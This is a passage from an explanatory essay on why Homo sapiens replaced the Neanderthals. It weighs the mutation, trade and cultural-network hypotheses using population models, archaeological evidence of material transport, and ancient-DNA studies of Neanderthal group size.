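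Later finds have mostly strengthened their case. People at Olorgesailie, in Kenya, used pigments about 300,000 years ago. Shell beads from Bizmoune Cave, in Morocco, are at least 142,000 years old. Someone at Blombos Cave, in South Africa, engraved a criss-cross pattern on ochre about 75,000 years ago.

Klein replies that such objects are rare and scattered before 50,000 years ago and common afterwards, and that some of the early examples are doubtful. He is right about the change in frequency. But people made beads 90,000 years before the proposed mutation, so they did not need it to make them, and beads are not evidence that later people had it. Some early African styles also disappeared after a few thousand years, which is easier to explain if people stopped making certain things than if they gained and then lost a genetic ability.

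Klein's hypothesis is also hard to reconcile with the genetic evidence. Estimates of when the ancestors of the San people of southern Africa began to separate from those of other living people range from just over 100,000 to about 300,000 years ago. San people have the same language ability and capacity to learn as everyone else, so Klein's mutation would have had to reach them after that separation began.

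It could have spread, because the populations continued to interbreed, but it would have needed a large advantage. Suppose a variant begins as one copy in a well-mixed population of *N* people, and each copy increases its carrier's number of surviving children by a fraction *s*. It reaches nearly everyone in roughly

(2/*s*) × ln(2*N*) generations.

With 10,000 people and a 1% advantage, this takes about 1,980 generations, or 57,000 years, which is longer than the time since Klein's proposed mutation. With a 5% advantage, it takes about 11,500 years. Spreading across a continent of partly separate populations would take longer.

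Such a rapid spread should also have left a long, nearly identical stretch of DNA around the successful variant in people everywhere today, because neighbouring DNA spreads with it. Geneticists have searched for such stretches, but no candidate from about 50,000 years ago is generally accepted. The best-known candidate was FOXP2, until researchers found that Neanderthals had the same form of its protein as modern humans.

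Australia may also be a problem for Klein's mutation hypothesis, though the evidence is mixed. Slimak and colleagues cite archaeological evidence that people had reached Australia by about 65,000 years ago, which required boats even when sea levels were low. If so, people could plan and carry out a sea crossing before Klein's mutation. But Aboriginal Australians have Neanderthal ancestry from interbreeding that the Ranis researchers date to 49,000–45,000 years ago. Either the early Australian date is wrong, or the first arrivals belonged to another population that contributed little or no ancestry to Aboriginal Australians today.

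These objections do not rule out a weaker version of Klein's idea, in which many genes, each with a small effect, may have gradually changed how people thought over the past 100,000 years or more. The slow rounding of the braincase fits this version, and neither archaeology nor genetics can exclude it. But a gradual change has no clear moment when *Homo sapiens* reached human-level intelligence, so it cannot explain why the lasting expansion began when it did.

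Even Klein's original version would not support the claim as usually stated, because the crucial difference would be between earlier and later *Homo sapiens*. The winner would have been one population within a species that had already existed for 250,000 years. On Klein's dates, the people of Ranis and Zlatý kůň also descended from that population, yet they disappeared.

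## Trade and division of labour

Early modern humans may have outlasted the Neanderthals because they organised their work better, even if individuals in both populations were equally intelligent. The best-known version of this idea comes from an economics paper, *How trade saved humanity from biological exclusion* (Horan, Bulte and Shogren, 2005), which argues that early modern humans specialised in different tasks and traded what they produced, whereas Neanderthals did not.

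"Biological exclusion" is what ecologists call competitive exclusion. When two populations live on the same limited resource, the one that can subsist on less displaces the other. It can do this without fighting or even meeting the other population, by thinning out the prey until the other can no longer feed itself.

### How the model works

Both populations in the model hunt the same animals, and each has a fertility rate, a death rate and a mixture of skilled and unskilled hunters. According to The Economist's *Homo economicus?* (2005), the economists first gave both populations the same values for most attributes and let them differ only in specialisation and trade. Among the early modern humans, the best hunters hunt, the worst make goods such as clothes and tools, and the two groups exchange meat for these goods. The Neanderthals do not trade, so even their best hunters have to spend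 time on other work.

In the economists' model, specialisation gave early modern humans more meat per person, so they had more children. Their growing population killed more prey, which left less for the Neanderthals. The Neanderthals died out 2,500 to 30,000 years after the competition began, depending on the numbers the economists chose. A difference in intelligence or strength could not have caused this result, because both populations had equal ability in everything except trade.

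History News Network's *Did Free Trade Kill Off the Neanderthals?* (2005), which reprints a New Scientist article, describes three other simulations in which the economists assumed that the Neanderthals' larger bodies made them better hunters. In two, the early modern humans still drove the Neanderthals to extinction within 7,000 years. In the third, both populations survived. Trade could therefore make up for a disadvantage in hunting, but not always.

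Two equations are enough to show how the prey links the two populations. They have the same form as those in Horan, Shogren and Bulte (2008), in *A Paleoeconomic Theory of Encephalization*, a later model of much earlier hominins. Let *X* be the amount of prey, and *N*₁ and *N*₂ the sizes of the two populations. The prey changes at the rate

d*X*/d*t* = *rX*(1 − *X*/*K*) − *h*₁*XN*₁ − *h*₂*XN*₂

The first term is the prey's natural growth, where *r* is its growth rate when it is scarce and *K* is the amount of prey the land would support without hunters. The other two terms are what the two populations catch. Each person catches *hX*, which falls as prey becomes scarcer because the animals are harder to find, and *h* is larger for a population that hunts more efficiently.

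Each human population then changes at the rate

d*N*/d*t* = *ρN*(*hX*/*S* − 1)

where *S* is the amount of meat per person that keeps the population steady, and *ρ* sets how quickly numbers respond to plenty or hunger. Growth stops when *hX* equals *S*, which happens when the amount of prey is *S*/*h*. The population with the lower value of *S*/*h* can still grow when the other has stopped. It keeps growing until it has reduced the prey to its own break-even level, where the other population must shrink.

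Trade matters in these equations only because it raises *h*. A population could gain the same advantage from better spears or from a lower *S*. Andrew Froehle and Steven Churchill estimated in 2009 that a Neanderthal needed 100 to 350 more kilocalories a day than an early modern human in a similar climate. If so, early modern humans could have lived on scarcer prey simply because they had smaller bodies.

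### An illustration with two bands

The following numbers are illustrative and don't come from the 2005 paper. In each of two bands, half the members hunt at a rate of 1.2 and half at a rate of 0.8. Each band must spend half its working hours on hunting and half on clothes, tools and shelter, and everyone is equally good at this other work.

In the first band, everyone hunts half the time, so the average hunting rate is 1.0. In the second, the good hunters hunt full time and the others do all the remaining work, so the average rate is 1.2 for the same total hours. The hunters trade meat for clothes and tools. People in the second band are no cleverer than those in the first and work no longer.

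Suppose the first band gets exactly enough meat when the amount of prey is 1. The second band gets enough when the amount is 1/1.2, or 0.83, so it can live where prey is 17% scarcer. At that level the first band gets only 83% of what it needs.

The equations also give the speed of the decline. If *ρ* is 0.02 per year, a population with 83% of the meat it needs shrinks by 0.02 × 0.17, or about 0.33% a year. Nobody would notice such a change within a lifetime. But a population of 10,000 would fall to a single person in

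ln(10,000) / 0.0033 = about 2,800 years.

The table repeats the calculation for smaller advantages.

| Hunting advantage from exchange | Share of its needs that the other population still gets | Years for 10,000 people to fall to one |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 83% | 2,800 |
| 5% | 95% | 9,700 |
| 2% | 98% | 23,500 |

A tenfold change in the advantage changes the time to extinction by a factor of more than eight, so the result depends heavily on how much exchange increased the catch. That increase depends on how unequal the hunters were. With rates of 1.05 and 0.95 instead of 1.2 and 0.8, the advantage falls to 5%. If everyone hunts equally well, assigning work by skill gives no advantage, although full-time hunters might still improve with practice.

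In *An individual-based comparative advantage model*, Smith used archaeological data on group size, the range of tasks and differences in skill to estimate the gain. His model also assigned each task to whoever was best at it, but it covered all the work needed for survival and allowed Neanderthals to cooperate too. In the model, cooperation benefited early modern humans by 17–19% and Neanderthals by 11–13%. If we treat these figures as increases in output, early modern humans had an advantage of about 5% (1.18/1.12). Even this estimate depends on early modern humans having lived in larger groups and done a wider range of work, which archaeologists can infer only from surviving remains.

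In this model, the winning population can be smaller than the one it replaces. Prey reproduces fastest at half of *K*, so hunters who reduce it below that level get less meat in the long run. Suppose *K* is four times the amount of prey the first band needs. When the second band reduces the prey by a further 17%, the yearly supply of meat falls by 12%. The second band's population would eventually be about 12% smaller than the first band's was, though the land would no longer support the first band at all.

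### What the simulated dates can show

The Economist wrote that the simulations' range of 2,500 to 30,000 years "nicely brackets reality". In 2005 researchers thought that Neanderthals had survived for about 10,000 years after early modern humans reached Europe. Newer estimates put the final overlap at 2,600 to 5,400 years, so only the faster simulations fit. The range would have included most plausible durations anyway, because its upper end is twelve times its lower end.

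A match with the real dates would also be weak evidence for trade in particular. Roberts and Bricher (2018), in *Modeling the Disappearance of the Neanderthals Using Concepts of Population Dynamics*, built a more general model of two human populations and their prey. They ran four simulations, each with a different cause for the Neanderthals' disappearance, and chose numbers that made the Neanderthals disappear within about 5,000 years of early modern humans' arrival. All four reproduced the timing, so we can't identify the real cause from the timing.

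The model's most basic assumption is that the two populations depended on the same prey. Roberts and Bricher cite good evidence for this. Animal bones from a French site that both populations used suggest that their diets were very similar. The chemistry of Neanderthal and early modern human bones also indicates that both mostly ate large plant-eating animals, although early modern humans ate more fish. Other researchers think Neanderthals hunted more in forests, which would have kept the two populations partly apart.

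Competitive exclusion is much weaker when each population has some food to itself. A group with fish, rabbits or plants to fall back on can survive when reindeer become scarce. According to History News Network, the palaeoanthropologist Eric Delson called the idea behind the 2005 model intriguing but objected that Neanderthals ate more than meat.

### How far stone and shell travelled

The economists also needed evidence that early modern humans traded and Neanderthals didn't. In a press release on Newswise, they argued that early modern humans in Europe, such as those of the Aurignacian and later Gravettian toolmaking cultures, imported many raw materials over long distances. They saw no evidence of trade or a formal division of labour among Neanderthals.

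Delson objected that the Gravettian began too late to have influenced the Neanderthals much. Newer dates strengthen his objection, because they place the start of the Gravettian about 34,000 years ago, some 6,000 years after the last Neanderthals. The economists' case therefore has to rely on evidence from the Aurignacian and from other early modern humans who lived before or during the overlap.

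Archaeologists can often match a stone tool to the outcrop it came from and measure the straight-line distance between the outcrop and the site. In the 1990s Jehanne Féblot-Augustins compiled such distances for much of Europe. Neanderthals made most of their tools from stone found within a few kilometres of where they used it. A small share came from much further away, sometimes more than 100 km, and the longest distances were in central Europe. Upper Palaeolithic people moved stone over long distances more often and in larger amounts than Neanderthals did.

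Early modern humans got some materials from farther away than Neanderthals did, but the difference is one of degree. Ludovic Slimak and Yves Giraud reported in 2007 that Neanderthals at Champ Grand, in central France, had flint from about 250 km away. In 2013 Marco Peresani and colleagues described a fossil seashell with traces of red pigment from a Neanderthal layer in Fumane Cave, in northern Italy. The shell's nearest likely source was more than 100 km away. Pierced shells from an early modern human site at Kostenki, in Russia, probably came from the Black Sea, more than 500 km to the south, and may be over 40,000 years old.

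| Material and place | Makers or users | Years ago | Distance from source (km) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obsidian, Olorgesailie, Kenya | Probably early *Homo sapiens* or close relatives | about 320,000–295,000 | mostly 25–50, up to 95 |
| Obsidian, Sibilo School Road, Kenya | Probably early *Homo sapiens* | about 200,000 | up to 166 |
| Flint, Champ Grand, France | Neanderthals | Middle Palaeolithic | about 250 |
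| Fossil shell, Fumane, Italy | Neanderthals | about 47,600–45,000 | more than 100 |
| Seashells, Kostenki, Russia | Early modern humans | about 45,000–42,000 | more than 500 |
| Eggshell beads, highland Lesotho | *Homo sapiens* | from about 33,000 | up to more than 300 |

Stone found far from its source did not necessarily get there by exchange. Hunter-gatherers travel a great deal, and those who follow reindeer for 200 km can pick up good flint on the way. The archaeologist Lewis Binford found that the Nunamiut of Alaska usually collected stone during journeys they made for other reasons.

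The amount of stone found at different distances may not distinguish exchange from travel either. If bands lived 50 km apart in a chain, and each kept half the flint it received and passed on the rest, about 6% (0.5⁴) would still be moving after 200 km. A single band that walked the whole way and lost or broke half its remaining tools every 50 km would also have about 6% left. Flint would become rarer with distance in the same way in both cases, although only the first involves exchange.

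Population density also makes the comparison harder. One band may use a territory more than 100 km across where people are sparse, but where they are numerous, a stone that travels that far must pass through several neighbours' land. Neanderthals had a small population, so a single band could have carried their long-distance stone the whole way without trade. The same could be true of early modern humans who had recently entered a region and were still spreading through it.

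Exchange is a more likely explanation when material comes from several directions at once, or from further away than any one band is likely to have travelled. The Kostenki shells are a fairly good candidate for exchange, though a group could have brought them while migrating from the south.

### Obsidian and ostrich-eggshell beads in Africa

Africa has better evidence, partly because obsidian, a volcanic glass, is easy to trace. Each volcano's obsidian has its own mixture of trace elements. Alison Brooks and colleagues reported in 2018 that people at Olorgesailie had obsidian from sources in several directions. Most lay 25 to 50 km away, but some were as far as 95 km. The team thought this was a sign of exchange between groups because the distances exceed the usual daily range of recent hunter-gatherers, though a group could still cover them as it moved around over a year.

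At Sibilo School Road, a site about 200,000 years old, Nick Blegen found that 43% of the stone artefacts were obsidian. Most of the obsidian came from the furthest of three sources, 166 km to the south. Tools left over from a long journey should be a small share of the total, so they are unlikely to explain this much obsidian. Either people regularly travelled that far, or they got obsidian from others who lived nearer the source.

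If it was exchange, it began about 150,000 years before *Homo sapiens* replaced the Neanderthals. In that case trade, like intelligence, can't explain on its own why the lasting expansion came so late. People may have traded more intensively later, or begun to exchange food and labour as well as stone, but obsidian can't show this.

Beads made from ostrich eggshell are the clearest evidence that objects passed between groups. In 2020, Brian Stewart and colleagues analysed beads from two rock shelters in the highlands of Lesotho. To work out where the ostriches had lived, they measured strontium in the beads. The forms of this metal vary between rocks, and it passes from the soil through plants into the birds' eggs. Most of the beads came from more than 100 km away, and some from more than 300 km. The oldest were about 33,000 years old, and people kept bringing in beads for tens of thousands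 of years.

Stewart's team compared this with *hxaro*, a custom of the Ju/'hoansi people of Botswana and Namibia, who give beads and other gifts to partners in distant camps. If the rains fail, a family can visit a partner whose land still has food and water. The economic benefit of hxaro is insurance against bad years, whereas the benefit in the 2005 model comes from letting the best hunters hunt.

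Older beads show contact over a much wider area. Jennifer Miller and Yiming Wang measured more than 1,500 eggshell beads from 31 African sites and found in 2022 that people in eastern and southern Africa made nearly identical beads between about 50,000 and 33,000 years ago. The regions are some 3,000 km apart, so the style probably spread through contact between neighbouring groups, with few if any beads carried the whole way.

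All this evidence concerns exchange between distant groups, but the gain in the 2005 model comes from exchange between a hunter and a toolmaker who could have lived in the same camp. A necklace from 300 km away doesn't show that its owner specialised. A band with no distant contacts could still divide its work by skill and get the full advantage. To test the model, we would need to know who hunted, who made the clothes and how they shared the meat.

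Neanderthals must have shared some of their food. A family could not have eaten a whole horse before it rotted, unless they dried or froze the meat. Horan, Bulte and Shogren (2006) mention in *Coevolutionary Investments in Human Speech and Trade* that Neanderthals cared for the sick and the old, who presumably ate food that others had obtained. One Neanderthal from Shanidar Cave, in Iraq, lived for years with a badly withered right arm. Such sharing doesn't prove that anyone specialised, but it makes a population in which everyone provided only for themselves look unrealistic. Any Neanderthal specialisation would reduce the advantage that the paper's model gives early modern humans.

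### Men, women and the division of labour

In most recent hunter-gatherer societies, men hunt most of the large animals, while women gather plants, catch small animals and often make clothing and other equipment. Children help with the safer tasks. In *What's a Mother to Do?* (2006), the archaeologists Steven Kuhn and Mary Stiner argued that Neanderthals probably lacked this division of labour, and that men, women and children all took part in hunting large game.

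Their evidence is mostly that Middle Palaeolithic sites in Eurasia contain few signs of the work that women do in recent societies. There are hardly any grinding stones for seeds, few remains of small animals that are hard to catch, and few bone tools for sewing. These finds become more common in the Upper Palaeolithic, first around the eastern Mediterranean.

Kuhn and Stiner thought this difference could have affected population growth. A group that lives mainly on large game goes hungry when the hunt fails, whereas one that also gathers plants and traps small animals can eat those instead. Hunting large animals at close range is also dangerous, and a small population recovers slowly from the deaths of young women. In the equations above, a wider diet is an extra source of food and fewer accidents mean a lower death rate. Either could give early modern humans an advantage even if both populations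 hunted equally well.

This explanation doesn't require a difference in intelligence. Kuhn and Stiner suggested that the division of labour developed in tropical or subtropical places, where plants and small animals are plentiful enough for some people to specialise in them. Cold parts of Europe had fewer of these foods, so Neanderthals had less reason to divide their work this way. Early modern humans would then have brought the custom with them when they moved north.

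Some later evidence, including Villa and Roebroeks' review of what Neanderthals ate, contradicts parts of Kuhn and Stiner's argument. In 2011 Amanda Henry and colleagues found plant starch, some of it apparently cooked, in the hardened plaque on Neanderthal teeth. This weakens the argument but does not refute it, because Kuhn and Stiner did not claim that Neanderthals never ate plants. Plant foods also leave so few remains that their absence from a site is weak evidence that its occupants did not eat them.

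In 2015, Almudena Estalrrich and Antonio Rosas looked for more direct evidence in the front teeth of 19 Neanderthals from sites in Spain, France and Belgium. They found longer scratches on women's teeth than on men's, so women may have used their teeth more often to hold materials for certain tasks. This is the best evidence that Neanderthal men and women did different work, but 19 people is a small sample, researchers can misjudge the sex of incomplete skeletons, and the scratches can't show who hunted.

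The comparison with recent hunter-gatherers may also be misleading. Randall Haas and colleagues reported in 2020 that a woman in Peru had been buried with a set of hunting tools about 9,000 years ago. They also reviewed early burials across the Americas and identified 11 women among the 27 people buried with tools for hunting large game. If *Homo sapiens* women still often hunted large animals about 9,000 years ago, we can't assume that early modern humans 45,000 years ago divided work by sex as most hunter-gatherers have in recent times.

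### Why would only one population trade?

The most serious objection to the 2005 model is that the economists assumed the advantage they were trying to explain. They gave trade to one population and not the other, so the simulations show what trade could do if this difference existed, but not whether it did. Econlib (2005) complained of "a high ratio of superfluous math to convincing evidence". The calculation is still useful because it shows that a modest difference in organisation could be enough for one population to displace the other, which is not obvious without numbers.

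Another problem is that trade may itself depend on intelligence. Salon's *The paleoeconomic case for free trade* (2006) objected that the model doesn't satisfactorily explain why early modern humans traded. Its writer first suggested that they had bigger brains, then, after learning that Neanderthal brains were larger, that they may have had a "greater capacity for rational thought". The economists themselves wrote in the Newswise release that specialisation and trade seem to require forward planning, innovation and complex social organisation, and that Neanderthals lacked all of these. If that is right, trade was only the means by which a difference in mental ability affected the outcome.

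Horan and colleagues acknowledged in 2006 that their earlier result did not explain why some species trade and others don't. They argued that trade is worthwhile only if enough other people do it, because someone who spends all day making clothes goes hungry if nobody will exchange meat for the clothes.

Suppose a person who does everything alone gets an amount of food *Y*. A specialist who finds a partner gains an extra *Z*, and one who doesn't find a partner gets only a fraction *κ* of *Y*. Looking for a partner and agreeing on terms costs *T* either way. Specialising pays if the chance of meeting someone willing to trade is greater than

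(*T* + (1 − *κ*)*Y*) / (*Z* + (1 − *κ*)*Y*).

For example, if *Y* is 1, *Z* is 0.2, *κ* is 0.9 and *T* is 0.05, the threshold is 0.15/0.3, or 50%. If more than half of the people someone meets are willing to trade, specialising is worthwhile and trade spreads until everyone does it, but if fewer than half are willing, trade disappears. Two equally intelligent populations could therefore settle into opposite habits if they started on different sides of the threshold.

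If the cost *T* falls to 0.02, the threshold drops to 40%. If it rises to 0.1, the threshold is 67%, and above 0.2, trade is never worthwhile. *T* is lower where people live closer together, because they spend less time looking for partners. The economists' best defence against the charge that an advantage in trade is really an advantage in intelligence is that Africa's climate supported a relatively dense population, which made trade more likely to develop there. They call the result likely but not inevitable, so even this theory doesn't imply that *Homo sapiens* had to win.

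However, the 2006 model also contains a biological difference. Better speech makes trading easier, and trade in turn favours people who speak well, so the two can reinforce each other over many generations. In the simulations, one population may develop speech and trade while another from the same ancestor develops greater strength and trades little. Horan and colleagues took the Neanderthals to be the second kind, relying on Philip Lieberman's reconstructions of the throat, according to which Neanderthals could not have had modern speech. Dediu and Levinson reject that view, and if they are right, the model gives no grounds for assuming that Neanderthals traded little.

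In their 2008 model of earlier hominins, Horan and colleagues linked cooperation to the brain more directly, by assuming that larger brains make groups easier to coordinate. The model did not cover Neanderthals, but their brains were at least as large as those of early modern humans, so the same assumption would make coordination similarly easy for both populations.

Population density is then the simplest remaining explanation for a difference in trade. Neanderthals lived in small, scattered groups, so a toolmaker would have had few people to trade with outside the camp, however intelligent everyone was. A group of ten or fifteen adults could hardly have supported a full-time toolmaker, and it would have been in serious trouble if its only good hunter was injured.

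## Social networks and cumulative culture

People in a small, scattered population have few others to trade with or learn from. The shortage of teachers could matter more, because most human technology is cumulative culture, meaning knowledge and technique that build up over generations beyond what one person could invent. Someone who grows up among kayak builders can learn to make a kayak, though nobody could invent one alone. Of two equally able populations, the one in which more people learn from one another may end up with better tools.

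### Henrich's model

*Demography and Cultural Evolution* (Henrich 2004) shows how this could work, using a model in which people differ in their skill at a task such as making spears. In each generation, *N* learners try to copy the most skilled person of the previous generation. Copying is difficult, so most end up less skilled than that person, but a few do better, through luck or by trying something new.

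The commonest result among the learners is lower than the best person's skill by an amount α, the loss in copying. Results vary around this value, and β sets how widely. Henrich described the variation with a Gumbel distribution, which looks like a bell curve with a longer tail on the high side. If *m* is the commonest result, the chance that a learner ends up below skill level *x* is

*F*(*x*) = exp(−e^(−(*x* − *m*)/β)).

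The average of this distribution is 0.577β above *m*. The chance that all *N* learners end up below *x* is *F*(*x*) to the power *N*, which gives the same curve shifted up by β ln *N*. The best of *N* learners is therefore, on average, β ln *N* above the average learner.

These results are enough to follow one generation to the next. The best person in the old generation is β ln *N* above that generation's average. The commonest result among the new learners is α below that person, and their average is 0.577β above the commonest result. Average skill therefore changes by

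β ln *N* − α + 0.577β = −α + β(0.577 + ln *N*).

Skill improves if there are more than e^(α/β − 0.577) learners, where α/β measures how hard the skill is to pass on.

| Difficulty (α/β) | Learners needed to keep the skill |
|---|---|
| 3 | 11 |
| 4 | 31 |
| 5 | 83 |
| 6 | 226 |
| 7 | 616 |
| 8 | 1,674 |

For a skill with a ratio of 6, a population of 1,000 learners gains about 1.5β per generation. If the same 1,000 people split into ten groups of 100 that never meet, each group loses about 0.8β per generation, even though the total population and people's intelligence haven't changed. An easier skill, with a ratio of 4, would keep improving in every group. *Chapter 13 Demography*, from a textbook on models of cultural evolution, stresses that the same way of learning can preserve simple skills while complex ones deteriorate.

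Small groups also lose skills by accident, for example if the only two people who can make a certain trap die in the same winter. *Cultural Innovations and Demographic Change* adds that large populations have more inventors. It calls the loss of complex technology in small populations the "Tasmanian effect", after Henrich's main example.

Intelligence still matters in the model, because more able learners would lose less in copying and so have a lower α. If α falls by 10%, a skill with a ratio of 7 then has a ratio of 6.3, and the number of learners it needs falls from 616 to 306. A modest improvement in learning can therefore have as much effect as doubling the population. Population size *could* explain a difference in technology between equally able populations, but we can't use the equation to determine whether they were equally able.

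### What happened in Tasmania?

Rising seas cut Tasmania off from mainland Australia at the end of the last ice age. Tasmanians could then learn only from one another, rather than from people across the continent. Henrich argued that over roughly the next 8,000 years, until Europeans arrived in the eighteenth century, they lost a series of valuable technologies, probably including bone tools, cold-weather clothing, tools with handles, nets, barbed spears, fishing spears, spear-throwers and boomerangs.

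About 4,000 people lived on the island when Europeans arrived, according to the usual estimates. If all of them had learned from the most skilled person, they could have kept any skill with a ratio below about 8.9. But many were children, men and women did different work, and people lived in separate groups. If 1,000 people were learning a given skill, the limit would fall to about 7.5.

Tasmanians were as intelligent as people elsewhere, so if Henrich is right, a human population can lose complex technology without becoming less intelligent.

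The evidence for the losses is uneven, however. Archaeologists have found bone tools and fish bones in older layers on Tasmania, and both disappear from the record around 4,000 to 3,500 years ago. Other items are counted as losses mainly because people on the mainland had them, and some of these may never have reached Tasmania. The losses may also have other causes. People used bone points to sew skins, for instance, and needed less warm clothing after the ice age. That could explain why Tasmanians stopped making bone points, but not the timing, because they kept making them for thousands of years after the climate warmed.

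### From one population to many groups

Adam Powell, Stephen Shennan and Mark Thomas extended the model in 2009. They simulated many groups spread over a landscape, in which people learned within their own group and sometimes moved to another. Groups reached higher skill levels when they lived closer together or when more people moved between them. A small band could therefore keep a difficult skill if it belonged to a large enough network.

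Powell and his colleagues then estimated past population densities from the DNA of living people. By their estimates, sub-Saharan Africa reached roughly 100,000 years ago the density that Europe had 45,000 years ago. This could explain why beads and engravings appeared in Africa long before they became common in Europe, and why some early African styles disappeared after a few thousand years, since a shrinking network can lose skills. The researchers concluded that the timing could be explained without an increase in mental capacity.

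Their explanation therefore doesn't need Klein's mutation, but it depends on estimates of population density from genetic data, which are very rough for such distant periods. Some of the oldest beads, from Bizmoune Cave, were also made at least 40,000 years before Africa supposedly became crowded enough.

### Group size in the laboratory

Experimenters can vary the number of people someone learns from while keeping average ability the same. In 2013 Maxime Derex and colleagues had groups of 2, 4, 8 or 16 people design arrowheads and fishing nets in a computer game. The net was much harder to make. Larger groups were better at improving the arrowhead and at keeping the good net design they started with, which small groups tended to lose.

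Michael Muthukrishna and colleagues, including Henrich, ran a similar test in the same year. Participants in each of ten "generations" learned to recreate a picture with unfamiliar software and left instructions for the next. Some could learn from one predecessor and others from five. By the end, the least skilled people with five teachers did better than the most skilled people with one. In a second task, tying knots, skill declined over the generations in both groups, but more slowly among those with five teachers.

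Other experiments found no such benefit. Christine Caldwell and Ailsa Millen asked people to make paper aeroplanes and found no advantage for larger groups. In 2019 Nicolas Fay and colleagues reported that aeroplanes improved when each person learned from one predecessor but not when they learned from two or four. People with several examples may have divided their attention among them and copied none well.

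In a 2016 experiment, Derex and Robert Boyd found that partly separated groups solved a problem more often than groups in which everyone could see everyone else's work. The separated groups tried different approaches and combined them later, while the fully connected groups quickly settled on one approach. If this applies outside the laboratory, living in separate bands would not necessarily have harmed Neanderthals, as long as the bands met now and then.

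These experiments last a few hours and use groups of no more than 16 people. They show that the mechanism in Henrich's model can operate and that it depends on the task, but they cannot show whether it mattered over thousands of years.

### Does population size explain real toolkits?

In 2016 Krist Vaesen, Mark Collard, Richard Cosgrove and Wil Roebroeks argued that the models work only under implausible conditions and conflict with the evidence. Their main theoretical objection was that Henrich's learners all copy the best practitioner, whereas children in many hunter-gatherer societies learn largely from their parents. If every learner copies a parent, the gain from copying the best person, β ln *N*, disappears. Average skill then changes by −α + 0.577β, regardless of population size.

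Henrich, Powell, Shennan, Thomas and others replied that many different models produce an effect of population size. People also keep learning after they leave their parents. A boy may learn to make arrows from his father and later copy a better hunter, so the size of his network still matters. Kim Hill and colleagues estimated in 2014 that a man among the Ache of Paraguay or the Hadza of Tanzania sees more than 300 other men make tools during his life. A male chimpanzee interacts with only about 20 other males.

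The evidence from recent societies is mixed. In 2010, Michelle Kline and Boyd compared fishing tools on ten Pacific islands or island groups. Hawaii, with about 275,000 people, had 71 kinds of tool, while Malekula, with about 1,100, had 13. Islands with more people generally had more kinds of tool, and more complex ones. However, Collard and colleagues found little relationship between population size and toolkits among hunter-gatherers. Climate predicted toolkits better, and people had more elaborate tools where the risk of failing to find food was greater.

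Henrich and his colleagues objected that such comparisons often use the size of a named ethnic group, which may have little to do with how many people someone can learn from. They also said Vaesen's team had ignored work linking population size to the rate of innovation. The objection about ethnic groups is reasonable, but it makes the theory harder to test, because almost any toolkit can fit the theory if *N* is the number of people in contact and nobody can count them.

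In an earlier reply to a critic, Henrich (2006) explained that "skill" in his model includes knowledge as well as manual technique. This makes the model more general but creates a similar problem, because archaeologists can count types of spear but can't measure what people knew about reindeer. For Neanderthals, the best independent evidence about contact comes from DNA.

### A community of about twenty

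Geneticists estimated the size of the Ranis population from long stretches of DNA that were identical in both copies of a person's genome, and they can study Neanderthal communities in the same way. Such stretches make up about 6% of the genome in the child of first cousins whose families are otherwise unrelated.

In *Genetic insights into the social organization of Neanderthals*, Skov, Peyrégne and colleagues (2022) studied eleven Neanderthals from Chagyrskaya Cave, in southern Siberia, and two from nearby Okladnikov Cave. The Chagyrskaya deposits are 59,000 to 51,000 years old. A man and a teenage girl shared enough DNA to be parent and child or full siblings. Their mitochondrial DNA differed, which ruled out siblings, so he was her father. Two others were related about as closely as a grandparent and grandchild. At least some of the group therefore lived at the same time.

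All eight people with good enough DNA had between 1.6% and 14.9% of their genome in long identical stretches, which point to shared ancestors within about ten generations. Because all eight had these stretches, Skov and colleagues concluded that the whole community was small. A single case might have reflected only an unusual family. The amounts were similar to those in mountain gorillas, which live in groups of 4 to 20.

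The team also compared the Y chromosome, which passes from father to son, with mitochondrial DNA, which children inherit from their mothers. The men's Y chromosomes had a common ancestor on average about 450 years earlier, compared with about 4,350 years for the mitochondrial DNA. We would expect this difference if men stayed where they were born and women arrived from elsewhere. In the best-fitting simulations, the community had 20 members, and 60–100% of its women came from other communities.

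An alternative was a community of 300 in which a few men fathered most of the children. It fitted less well, but the difference in the statistical score was only 1.2, which statisticians usually consider too small to rule it out. Skov and colleagues preferred the smaller community partly because it agreed with other evidence, such as footprints.

A group of 20 is far below the 226 learners needed for a skill with a ratio of 6. But women who moved between groups could have taken knowledge with them, and about a dozen linked communities would have had 226 people, though many were children. So the Chagyrskaya people may have lived in tiny groups without being limited to what their own group knew. They lived at the eastern edge of the Neanderthals' range, where isolation was probably greatest.

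### Thorin and the missing neighbours

Thorin, a Neanderthal man from Mandrin in the Rhône valley, seems to have belonged to a much more isolated population. In *Long genetic and social isolation in Neanderthals before their extinction*, Slimak, Vimala and colleagues (2024) estimate that his lineage separated from that of other late Neanderthals about 103,000 years ago. They found no sign that the lineages had interbred since, although other Neanderthals lived in neighbouring regions. The two copies of his genome were identical in stretches of at least five million letters that made up about 7% of its length. Some of these stretches were very long, which suggests his parents were closely related.

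If Thorin lived about 50,000 years ago, his ancestors had avoided, or never met, other known Neanderthals for some 50,000 years. The tools in his layers also differ from those of neighbouring regions. Slimak and colleagues think Neanderthals may generally have lived in small, isolated groups, which would have put them at a disadvantage against early modern humans with larger networks.

The case for long isolation depends on Thorin's date. The first estimate from his mitochondrial DNA was about 100,000 years ago, which would mean that he lived soon after his lineage branched off and that there was no long isolation to explain. Radiocarbon and other methods instead put him between 52,000 and 42,000 years ago, and the chemistry of one of his teeth fits the cold, open landscape of that period. When the team added an age of 50,000 years for Thorin to its calculation, the estimated ages of two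 other Neanderthals moved closer to those of the layers they came from. This supports the later date, although the calculation could not confirm Thorin's age because it assumed it.

His isolation may also have been less complete than it looks. A tooth from Couvin, Belgium, about 600 km to the north, belongs to the same branch of mitochondrial DNA, and Bossoms Mesa and colleagues suggest that this maternal lineage was once widespread in western Europe. The tooth poses the same dating problem, since dating by DNA alone gives an age of more than 100,000 years, while animal bones from its layer are less than half that old. Slimak and colleagues also found that another French Neanderthal, from Les Cottés, had ancestors from a different, otherwise unknown lineage, so at least some long-separated groups eventually mixed.

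### The Neanderthals of Belgium and France

Bossoms Mesa and colleagues published the most direct challenge to the idea that all Neanderthals were isolated and inbred. They obtained DNA from 27 Neanderthals from ten sites in Belgium and France, most of them in the Meuse Basin. The DNA of one woman, from Goyet in Belgium, was preserved well enough for the team to sequence her complete genome to high quality. She did not have the excess of long identical stretches of DNA found at Chagyrskaya, so her parents were probably not close relatives. Neanderthals from different Meuse Basin sites were also genetically similar, as we would expect if their groups were in contact.

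The team found no first cousins or closer relatives among the individuals it could test. That result is less informative than it seems, because the Goyet bones may not come from one community. Their chemistry suggests that these people grew up elsewhere, and cut marks suggest that other people ate them. The remains include a newborn boy, but none of the women the team tested was his mother.

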